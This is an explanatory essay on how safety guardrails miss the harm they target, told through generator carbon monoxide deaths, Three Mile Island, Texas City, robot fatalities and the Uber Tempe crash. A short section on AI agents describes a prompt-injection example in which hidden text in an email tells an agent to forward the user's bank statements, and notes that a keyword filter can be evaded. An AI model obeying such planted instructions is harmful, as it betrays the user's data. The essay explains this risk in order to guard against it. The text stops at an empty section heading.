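# Measuring where irreversible harm occurs before choosing what a guardrail watches

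## What a guardrail watches and how it can miss the harm

A guardrail is a mechanism, separate from the task itself, that blocks, limits or flags actions to prevent harm. Examples include a relief valve that opens when the pressure in a chemical plant's tank gets too high, a force limit that stops a robot arm when it presses too hard, and a filter that blocks certain commands from an AI system operating a computer. Designers usually choose what a guardrail responds to before anything has gone wrong, based on how they expect harm to occur. If harm occurs in some other way, the guardrail can work as designed and still fail to prevent it.

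Most of the vocabulary for this comes from safety engineering, and a household example can explain it. Suppose the power has failed in a house with smoke alarms, and the owner is running a portable generator in the attached garage. The generator gives off carbon monoxide (CO), a colorless, odorless gas that smoke alarms do not detect. *Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Deaths Associated with the Use of Consumer Products* (Topping, 2025), a report for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that 204 Americans died of accidental CO poisoning from consumer products in 2021. Generators accounted for 102 of those deaths, and 86 percent of the 204 came from exposure at home.

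### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The generator in the garage is a hazard from the minute it starts. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of teaching slides on the hazard-analysis method STPA, adds that a hazard turns into a loss when it meets the worst surroundings. The generator is still a hazard when the garage door is wide open and the wind is blowing outward, though the family may notice nothing.

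A harm path is the sequence of events from a hazard to a particular harm. Here the exhaust collects in the garage and seeps indoors, and people breathe it. CO binds to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, about 250 times as strongly as oxygen does. According to Topping, people get headaches, nausea and confusion once CO has taken up about a tenth of their hemoglobin. Above a fifth they can lose consciousness and die, though healthy adults usually survive until the share passes half. Engine exhaust can raise the level so fast that people collapse before they can leave. A guardrail could step in anywhere along this path, but a warning helps only if it comes while people are still conscious and able to act on it.

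Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that nobody can undo within the time and cost that matter to those harmed. A single hazard can cause harms that differ widely in how reversible they are. In carbon monoxide poisoning, the gas eventually unbinds from the blood and some symptoms go away, but death is permanent, and some of the nerve damage that appears after severe poisoning may be too.

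A constraint is the condition that a guardrail enforces, and the monitored variable is what the guardrail measures. For example, some newer generators have an automatic CO shut-off. Its constraint is that the engine may not run while CO around the machine is above a set level. Its monitored variable is the concentration at a sensor beside the engine. The family cares about the concentration in the bedroom, which nobody is measuring. With robots, too, the measurement can miss what matters. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a gripper can close without grasping anything.

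The smoke alarm and the shut-off also respond differently, since the alarm only alerts people while the shut-off stops the engine. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word guardrail for systems that both monitor and intervene, and that the robot's own planning software cannot bypass, which would exclude an alarm. The broader sense, which includes alarms, is more useful for studying failures because many real safeguards only flag a problem and then depend on someone noticing and dealing with it.

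An incident is an event in which a real party suffered harm. A near miss is an event that followed a harm path but stopped before the harm occurred. For example, a neighbor sees a generator running in a garage and switches it off before the fumes make anyone ill. Failed tests and attacks that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory are neither incidents nor near misses.

Writers on AI disagree about where to draw these lines. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards", a term it uses for both events and conditions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. An AI equivalent of the neighbor's visit would count as an incident under the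 second paper's definition but not the first's. Anyone comparing incident counts has to check which definition each one uses.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and permissions that let it act. The model is trained to produce text, which can include requests to use tools, such as running a command, sending an email or refunding a customer. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request, until the job is finished. The permissions are the accounts, passwords and keys that determine what those requests can reach. If a model has a tool that runs database commands and an account with the right to delete, it can destroy a company's customer records by writing a command that would otherwise have no effect.

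Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will act against its user. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last year's bank statements to a stranger. The user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model has no certain way to tell which it should obey.

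### Four ways to miss

The simplest way a guardrail can fail is by watching for the wrong hazard. A house can have working smoke alarms and still have nothing that detects carbon monoxide (CO). UL Standards & Engagement, which writes safety standards for both kinds of alarm, surveyed 2,010 US adults in May 2026. Thirty-four percent owned no CO alarm, and 27 percent wrongly believed that CO has a smell that would help them notice a leak.

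The death records point the same way, though they are incomplete. CPSC's *Fatal Incidents Associated with Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Poisoning from Engine-Driven Generators* covers 710 fatal incidents from 2011 through 2021, involving generators and other engine-driven tools. Investigators established whether a CO alarm was present in only 159 of them, and 131 of those had none. That is about four in five, compared with roughly one in three people in the survey. I would not use this gap to measure the value of an alarm, because alarm status is missing for 77 percent of the incidents, the years differ, and households that run an engine indoors may differ from other households in many ways.

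It helps to write down the loss before thinking about its cause. A glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, a software organization, repeats the STPA handbook's tip that a statement of losses should not mention particular components or causes. "Someone in the house dies" is therefore a better statement than "the house catches fire," which leads to a smoke alarm and leaves out carbon monoxide.

A guardrail can also target the right hazard but measure a variable that does not track it. CPSC describes a CO poisoning that killed three people even though their generator had a CO shut-off and its seller advertised it as certified to a voluntary safety standard. The generator stood outdoors with its exhaust pointing at an exterior door. The gas got inside, but apparently too little built up around the generator to trip the sensor, and the engine ran until the tank was empty.

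The sensor was in a reasonable place. CPSC counted 581 generator deaths in houses, apartments and other fixed homes over the eleven years. In 532 of them, the generator was inside the home or in an attached garage, carport or barn, where gas would be expected to collect around the machine. Only 28 deaths involved a generator outside. A variable can track harm well in the most common cases and still track it badly in rarer ones.

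Smoke alarms have a milder version of the problem. Fire tests by NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, found that alarms with ionization sensors respond somewhat better to flaming fires, while photoelectric alarms often respond considerably faster to smoldering ones. According to an ABC7 News consumer guide, the test button on some carbon monoxide alarms checks the circuitry but not the gas sensor, so the alarm may beep even if the sensor is dead. Similarly, a filter that searches an AI agent's commands for the word "delete" would miss a command that overwrites a file with an empty one, even though the same data is lost.

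A guardrail can also measure the right thing at the wrong point in the sequence. CPSC mentions cases in which a CO alarm sounded inside the house while the victim was in the garage. Its staff think the victim had most likely collapsed before enough gas seeped indoors to set off the alarm. The constraint itself should therefore include timing. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) lists the ways a command can cause a hazard, including coming too early, too late or out of order, stopping too soon, and going on too long. The constraints that follow from his list specify times. For example, a controller must give a certain command within a set number of seconds of a certain event.

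Acting promptly can also be a mistake. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the robot's plan and freeze it in mid-motion, still holding the pan. They instead propose two gates, one that screens plans before the robot commits to them and another that adjusts its movements as it carries them out. The robot would keep moving but stay a meter from the child, though 30 centimeters would be enough to avoid a collision. This is a worked example, and they report no trial of it. It shows why one checkpoint may not be enough, since a robot can stumble while carrying out an approved plan or follow a bad plan without exceeding its movement limits.

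Finally, a guardrail may cover normal operation but lapse during maintenance, recovery or some other mode. Of the 28 fatal incidents in which CPSC knew that a CO alarm was present, the alarm sounded in 11. In another 11 it had no power, nine times because the batteries were dead, missing or inserted the wrong way round, and twice because a plug-in alarm was in a dead socket. The plug-in failures involved only three deaths, but they illustrate the problem better because people often run generators when the mains supply is off. Storms and other faults in the power supply lay behind 114 of the 624 generator incidents, and disconnection by the power company behind another 100. An alarm that needs a live socket therefore stops working when somebody is likely to start a generator. CPSC (2026) advises alarms that run on batteries or have a battery backup. Protections in factories and software can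 lapse in a similar way during start-up, repair work and restoring from a backup, when people may switch them off or work through accounts that the usual checks do not cover.

These categories overlap. The alarm that sounded too late for the person in the garage could equally be said to have measured the wrong variable, since CO in the hallway is a poor measure of CO beside the engine. Choosing the right category matters less than finding a fix. An alarm in the garage might have helped, but a second one in the hallway would also have sounded too late.

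### Three questions for every case

What did the guardrail watch? Where did the harm arise? And what measurement, available beforehand, would have shown the difference?

For the generator outside the door, the shut-off measured CO beside the machine, but the harm occurred inside the house. A trial run with the exhaust aimed at the door and a CO meter indoors would probably have shown this. Death records from before the 2018 voluntary standard would probably have shown it too. CPSC's figures for 2011 through 2017 include nine fatal incidents in which the generator was outside a fixed home, usually too near an open window or vent. Those incidents accounted for 15 of 377 deaths, or 4 percent. A designer who had seen that figure might still have put the sensor on the machine, with good reason, but would have known which deaths it was unlikely to prevent.

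The phrase "available beforehand" in the third question needs defending, because in hindsight people can find a telling measurement for nearly every disaster. Somebody must have already taken the measurement, or been able to take it with the means at hand, and its result must contradict what the designers assumed. In some cases no such measurement existed, so better records would not have changed the choice of guardrail. The designers would have had to find the path to the harm by reasoning about the system or deliberately trying to break it.

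## Industrial plants that guarded against the wrong accident

Measurements that pointed to the danger existed before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Texas City refinery in 2005. Both plants had safeguards, and some worked as designed. But the people responsible had prepared mainly for a different kind of accident, and the readings they trusted looked reassuring while the danger grew.

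### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, was a nuclear reactor cooled by a closed loop of water under enough pressure to prevent boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure climbed too high. If the loop lost enough water to uncover the fuel, the fuel would overheat and start to break up, and this damage could not be repaired.

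Designers and regulators had closely studied one version of this accident, the sudden break of a very large pipe. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), found that they had looked for the worst possible equipment failure and come to assume that a plant able to survive it needed little analysis of "less important" accidents. But a large break drains the loop so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, while a small leak can develop over hours, and its outcome can depend on what the operators do. A plant can therefore be well protected against a large break while its operators have poor instruments and training for handling a small leak.

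The accident began shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should. The reactor shut down eight seconds after the pumps stopped, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open, and water and steam kept escaping through it. The light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

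About two minutes in, the falling pressure automatically triggered the emergency pumps, which correctly began injecting roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators were watching the rising water level in the pressurizer. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Within a few minutes they had shut off one pump and cut the total flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

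The water level in the pressurizer was a poor guide to how much water the reactor held. Five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

The crew closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, but nearly another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency pumps back up. More than a third of the cooling water had drained away in the first 100 minutes. The President's Commission, often called the Kemeny Commission, estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. It concluded that the emergency pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not turned them down.

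The outer defenses did much better. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling loop alone. But the focus on large breaks left a weakness in these defenses too. During licensing, the utility and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had agreed that a large break would take weeks to produce a significant concentration of hydrogen in the containment building. The small leak produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to burn or explode, which raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

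The light tracked the command sent to the valve, and the operators watched the water level in the pressurizer. The harm occurred in the reactor core, where the fuel was losing its cover of water. Together, the pressure and temperature of the cooling water would have shown that it was boiling. The control room displayed both, but the Commission found that no instrument combined them into a direct indication of boiling, and the crew also had more than 100 alarms to attend to.

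Another clue was the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve. An emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators testified that the pipe normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. Because the plant had tolerated this small leak, the crew dismissed the best evidence of a large one, pipe temperatures that eventually reached 285°F.

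### The warning from Davis-Besse

A very similar event had already happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed.

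Several people recognized the danger of the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable," that the core would have been uncovered, and that fuel might have been damaged. In January 1978, an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, separately analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told the utilities what their operators should do. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a federal risk analysis, had also rated small leaks more likely than large breaks.

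So the problem was more a failure to get data to the people who could use it than a shortage of data. The Commission complained that important safety issues were often raised and studied but not resolved. Another sensor alone would not have fixed that. With the instruments the plant already had, operators could have followed an instruction to leave the emergency pumps running whenever pressure fell and level rose.

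### The overfilled tower at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The 170-foot tower separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. In normal operation it held about six and a half feet of liquid at the bottom. Its level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, so nothing measured the liquid level in the 160 feet or so above that.

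The night shift had begun filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the accident. A second alarm, set slightly higher, never sounded, and nobody noticed. Crews routinely overfilled the tower during startups because they expected the level to drop later and feared that losing the flow at the bottom would damage a furnace. The day shift restarted the feed at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later calculated how much liquid the tower held and compared it with the reading in the control room.

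| Time | Transmitter reading | Level that reading implied | Level CSB calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the overnight fill | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading was too low and moving the wrong way. In a 2007 statement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"*, the CSB said technicians had calibrated the transmitter from outdated data sheets, probably unrevised since 1975. Once liquid covered the instrument completely, its reading also depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated the liquid. The operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading seemed to confirm that everything was normal.

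At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside. The weight of the liquid in the pipe opened three relief valves near the bottom. The valves protected the tower from excessive pressure, as designed, but they discharged into a drum from the 1950s whose stack opened into the air, with no flare to burn off the vapor. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid shot out of the stack in just under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

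Better use of the existing flow meters would have exposed the error. At 10:10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower. The outlet valve was shut, but a faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even going by the faulty reading, the difference was enough to raise the level by about 30 feet an hour if the liquid stayed in the tower, yet the level transmitter showed a slow fall. The refinery could have configured the control panel to show inflow and outflow on the same screen and to calculate the total liquid in the tower, but it had done neither.

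Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, found in a 1996 analysis that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as in normal operation. Several protections were also missing during the Texas City startup. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter, but supervisors postponed its repair until after the startup. A sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The refinery's rules required a formal safety review before the restart, including confirmation that nonessential people had left the area, but nobody carried it out.

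### The injury rate as a measure of safety

BP's managers monitored the personal injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries for every 100 full-time workers per year. BP counted a death the same as an injury. Most of the events counted are slips, falls and similar accidents that hurt one worker at a time, and they happen often enough to give managers a regular figure to act on. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions in the plant's equipment. These are rare but can kill many people at once, and precautions against falls, such as wearing a harness or holding a handrail, do not prevent liquid from escaping a tower.

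In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. Leaks and other losses of containment there rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that count but did not base management decisions on it. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and the staff who wrote its 2005 safety plan warned that someone would likely be killed there within 12 to 18 months. According to the CSB, BP's senior refining executives considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because the injury rate had improved. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever."

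The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined whether the problem went beyond one site. The panel visited BP's five US refineries, interviewed staff and surveyed the workforce. It found that BP had wrongly treated improving injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable at all five, which created false confidence. BP's instructions barred the panel from investigating what caused the explosion, so its findings are evidence about how the company judged its own safety. CSB's account of the executives' decision links that habit more directly to the Texas City explosion.

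CSB also criticized the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery that reduced its falls and cuts could draw fewer inspections even while it leaked more. CSB recommended that the industry and unions develop indicators of process safety. According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a 2025 review, the oil industry's trade association released a standard set in 2010. After the accident, BP began to track fires, leaks and overdue inspections, among other measures.

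The injury rate was still worth keeping because it tracked a real source of harm, but managers were wrong to use it as a measure of explosion risk, which it barely reflected. The leak count had weaknesses too. It gives small and large leaks the same weight and depends on people reporting them, and workers at Texas City sometimes feared punishment for reporting problems. But a leak, unlike most twisted ankles, is at least an early step on the harm path to an explosion.

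### A silent alarm and 34 control-system failures

A much smaller case, with no injuries mentioned, shows the same fault in a single instrument. It is described in "Control", a chapter of *What Went Wrong?* by the process safety expert Trevor Kletz. A plant drew its firefighting water from a supply that normally had plenty of pressure. If the pressure fell, an alarm would sound and staff would bring in another supply. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but the alarm stayed silent because pressure was trapped in the pipe beyond the closed valve. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but they had measured pressure, which is usually high when it is.

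Briefly opening a hydrant during a test would probably have revealed the problem, because the trapped pressure would have collapsed with no flow to restore it. Testing the alarm by lowering the pressure at the sensor would not have revealed it, because the sensor was working.

Kletz opens the chapter with a finding by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that inadequate specification was the main cause of control-system failures. A specification states what a system must do and in what conditions. If it is wrong, the system will fail even if engineers build and maintain it flawlessly. The finding comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide first published in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), HSE described 12 incidents in detail, summarized another 22, and assigned each of the 34 a primary cause. The incidents included crushing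 deaths, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list. The counts below are calculated from HSE's percentages.

| Where the primary cause lay | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In 22 incidents, or about two-thirds, the main fault lay in specification, design or installation, so it was present before the system entered service. This supports checking what a safeguard is supposed to measure before spending heavily on making it reliable, and checking again after changes to the plant, which account for another seven incidents.

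The exact percentages are less reliable. Even if the 34 incidents had been drawn at random, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share due to specification would run from about 29 to 61 percent. Changes and maintenance differ by only two incidents. HSE also wrote the guide to raise awareness and used cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented, so incidents with obscure or unforeseeable causes were less likely to be included. The analysis hasn't changed since 1995, so every incident is more than 30 years old, although HSE still considered the lessons valid in 2003.

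Assigning a single primary cause is also difficult. At an industry conference, the HSE inspector Steve Shaw described a different study of around 100 serious incidents, and SOE's *safety first* quotes him as saying "there is always more than one cause." Texas City could go in several rows of HSE's table. The transmitter's short span looks like a specification error, its obsolete calibration might count as a change that nobody followed up, and the postponed repair belongs under maintenance. An analyst's choice of row would affect both the percentages and the remedy readers take from them.

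The sample also omits the number of control systems with poor specifications that never caused an incident. Without that number, the 44 percent cannot be used to estimate how likely a poor specification is to lead to harm. It describes where investigators located the main fault after harm or a dangerous failure. It is still useful for deciding what to inspect, particularly where it agrees with detailed cases such as the valve light and the firefighting alarm.

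### How far hindsight distorts these diagnoses

Before the accidents, the warning signs did not stand out. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe was often hot, and the crew had been trained to watch the water level. Texas City's operators had seen high liquid levels and departures from the written procedure at most of the 19 startups in the previous five years. None of those startups had ended in a similar explosion, so the shortcuts seemed safe.

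The Kemeny Commission concluded that, given the deficiencies it found, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable." Its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because it studied one accident at one plant and had no count of similarly deficient plants that ran for decades without damaging a core. Its claim that running the emergency pumps would have saved the core is better supported, because it depends on physics and engineering calculation.

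Warnings written before an accident are less distorted by hindsight, but some are more useful than others. The Babcock & Wilcox memo identified the failure, the operators' likely mistake and the probable damage, which was enough to justify a specific instruction to every plant with that type of reactor. The Texas City safety plan predicted a death without saying how it would happen, so it justified concern but gave little indication of which instrument to fix. Earlier releases at the refinery were more specific evidence. The drum and stack involved in the explosion had released flammable vapor eight times before, and by CSB's account the refinery investigated no more than three of those releases.

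Investigators can also agree on the events and disagree about the cause. BP's own report, as EHS Today (2005) described it, stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures. Earlier investigations had likewise attributed Three Mile Island to operator error. The CSB and the Kemeny Commission accepted that operators had made the accidents worse, but asked why their actions had seemed sensible at the time. They found misleading instruments, poor training and earlier warnings that had led to no action. Their approach leads to better guardrails, because retraining one crew leaves the display unchanged, and the next operator who faces it is likely to make the same mistake.

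But deeper explanations, such as budget cuts, overdue repairs or a complacent culture, also fit many plants that never explode. The Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, yet only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. Such findings may justify a general overhaul, but they don't identify the tower, valve or trailer where people will die.

At Texas City, though, one revealing check was available beforehand. On March 22, the day before the explosion, technicians started testing the unit's critical alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because there was no time. The supervisor then initialed the startup procedure to show that the checks were complete. A full round of tests should have covered the high-level alarm that did not sound that night.

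## Robots and automated vehicles that were hurt by unwatched situations

Much of the recorded harm from industrial robots happened while someone was fixing, cleaning or adjusting the equipment, just as the Texas City tower overflowed during a restart after maintenance. A typical factory robot is a powerful arm that repeats programmed movements inside a fenced area called a cell. The gate in the fence has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. These guardrails keep people away from the robot during production, but someone has to go inside when a part jams.

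### Deaths during repairs

For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. In at least 24 of them (59 percent), somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The records describe the work in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 deaths the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power.

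The true share may be higher than 59 percent, because some descriptions were too short to mention maintenance. The recorded share rose from 42 percent of deaths in 1992–2004 to 73 percent in 2005–2017, but the census allowed longer descriptions from 2011, so the rise may only reflect better records. The figures can't show how much more dangerous an hour of maintenance is than an hour of normal production, because nobody counted the hours. Only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, too few to work out how often a guard was open, bypassed or missing.

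OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents, though not necessarily most, happened outside normal operation. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarizes a Swedish series of 36 injuries, of which 15 occurred during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation.

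The death that Sanderson and colleagues investigated is hard to put in either group. In July 1984, a robot at a die-casting plant was lifting metal parts out of one machine, dipping them in a cooling tank and loading them into a press. Each cycle took about a minute. Safety rails with an interlocked gate separated the robot from the workers. The plant had also installed a steel "safety pole" to block the arm if it swung out of control.

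The gate's interlock worked only if someone used the gate, and there were unguarded gaps of 32 and 19 inches elsewhere. An operator with 15 years' experience got in through a gap or past the rails, probably to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung around and pinned him against the safety pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and a coworker found him only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. He had gone into cardiac arrest, and he died of brain damage five days later.

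The pole was meant to guard against a robot that departed from its program, but the robot was following it when it killed the worker. Neither he nor the managers had noticed that the pole left too little room behind the robot for a person. Moving the robot slowly through its full range and measuring the gap would have revealed this. The investigators recommended against such poles and suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. X-rays showed no damage to bones or internal organs, and the coroner saw no signs of crushing. There was no autopsy, but these findings suggest that the continued pressure did more harm than the initial blow, and that he might have survived if the robot had backed off at once.

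Sanderson and colleagues thought the main cause may have been the man's own behavior, since he had been told to stay out of the cell while the robot was running. But he had finished the manufacturer's training course only three weeks earlier, and coworkers had seen him inside with the robot running before. In four similar robot deaths in Japan, experienced workers had entered to deal with a problem. The company closed the gaps with a fence. Changing the equipment is likely to work better than another warning, as with the misleading displays at Three Mile Island.

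Maintenance can also set a robot moving. In a case from OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot hit the worker. The system monitored whether light reached the sensor, which did not indicate whether anyone was in the way.

The usual protection is lockout, in which workers cut the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can restore it. But a technician sometimes needs the power on to find a fault or program a movement. OSHA advises using manual mode for such work inside the cell, but warns that some automatic-mode safeguards may then be inactive.

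### Injuries the fence was not built for

Deaths are a small part of the harm, and records that include nonfatal injuries show different kinds of injury. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 accidents that US employers reported to OSHA as severe between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke legs and feet. The study recommends guards that can detect individual extremities. A sensor that reliably detects a person walking into a cell may still miss a hand reaching in.

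Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, included less severe injuries and found 1,076 claims. About 85 percent involved only medical care or no more than a week off work, and cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. But six claims for permanent total disability accounted for 49 percent of the total cost. The number of claims could fall even if none of those six were prevented, much as BP's injury rate did not reflect the risk of an explosion.

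Falls, slips and trips made up 11 percent of the Ohio claims and 30 percent of the cost. Limiting a robot arm's force does little to protect someone who falls off the machine while servicing it. It is useful that the claims database counts such falls as robot-related, because a record restricted to collisions would omit them.

Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they counted claims without measuring how many people worked near robots or for how long. The claim descriptions also lacked the detail needed to examine the guards closely. In 55 percent of claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was caged, and in 33 percent they couldn't tell whether it had power. Adding those two facts to the claim form would help designers more than collecting many more claims without them.

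### The 2025 robot safety standard

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 includes commissioning, maintenance and decommissioning as well as ordinary operation. The 2025 revision replaced the 2011 editions of both parts.

*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, describes the main changes. The old edition required the same reliability from nearly all safety-related controls. Part 2 now lists each safety function of a robot installation separately, with its own default reliability level. Designers can depart from the default if they do a fuller risk assessment.

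Two of the functions matter especially to someone working inside the cell. An enabling function, which the standard requires under certain conditions, lets the robot move only while the person holds down a switch and stops it when they let go. A reduced-speed function, which is mandatory, limits movement to 250 millimeters (about 10 inches) a second. OSHA's manual gives the same limit for programming under the earlier standard. The revision also changes the rules on starting, restarting and resetting a robot, which is when the worker with the clean reflector was hurt. The Robot Report lists new requirements for operating modes too.

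Part 2 also includes limits on force and pressure for robots that work beside people without a fence. It distinguishes a brief push, after which the person can move away, from clamping, which traps the person. The 1984 operator was trapped, so the important measurement would have been how hard and how long the robot kept pressing on him.

Part 1 now accepts less reliable controls for very weak robots. This is reasonable if the arm is the only hazard, but a weak arm can hold a sharp blade, and OSHA warns that even robots that can lift at most 3 kilograms can be part of very dangerous applications.

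The interlock on the die-casting cell's gate could not have protected a man who didn't use the gate, even if it had met the highest reliability level in the standard. The risk assessment therefore has to cover how people actually get in, and why. It is too early to know whether the revision has reduced injuries, because the three US datasets end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, and the European Union recognized the new edition under its machinery law only in September 2026.

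### The pedestrian in Tempe

A fenced robot can simply stop if anyone comes in, but an automated car shares the road with people and has to predict where they will go. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

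The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

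With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger, or the human operator time to take over. By the time the delay ended, braking within the limits Uber had set could no longer prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before hitting her at about 39 miles an hour.

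The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results suggest that leaving it on could have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

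The delay was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, but the harm came from braking too late. Pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a test track, away from any marked crossing, would probably have exposed both the classification problem and the delay. Uber's crash history would have been much less useful. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. Anyone who chose guardrails from that list alone would have focused on preventing other vehicles from hitting the test car from behind or the side.

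### The second movement in San Francisco

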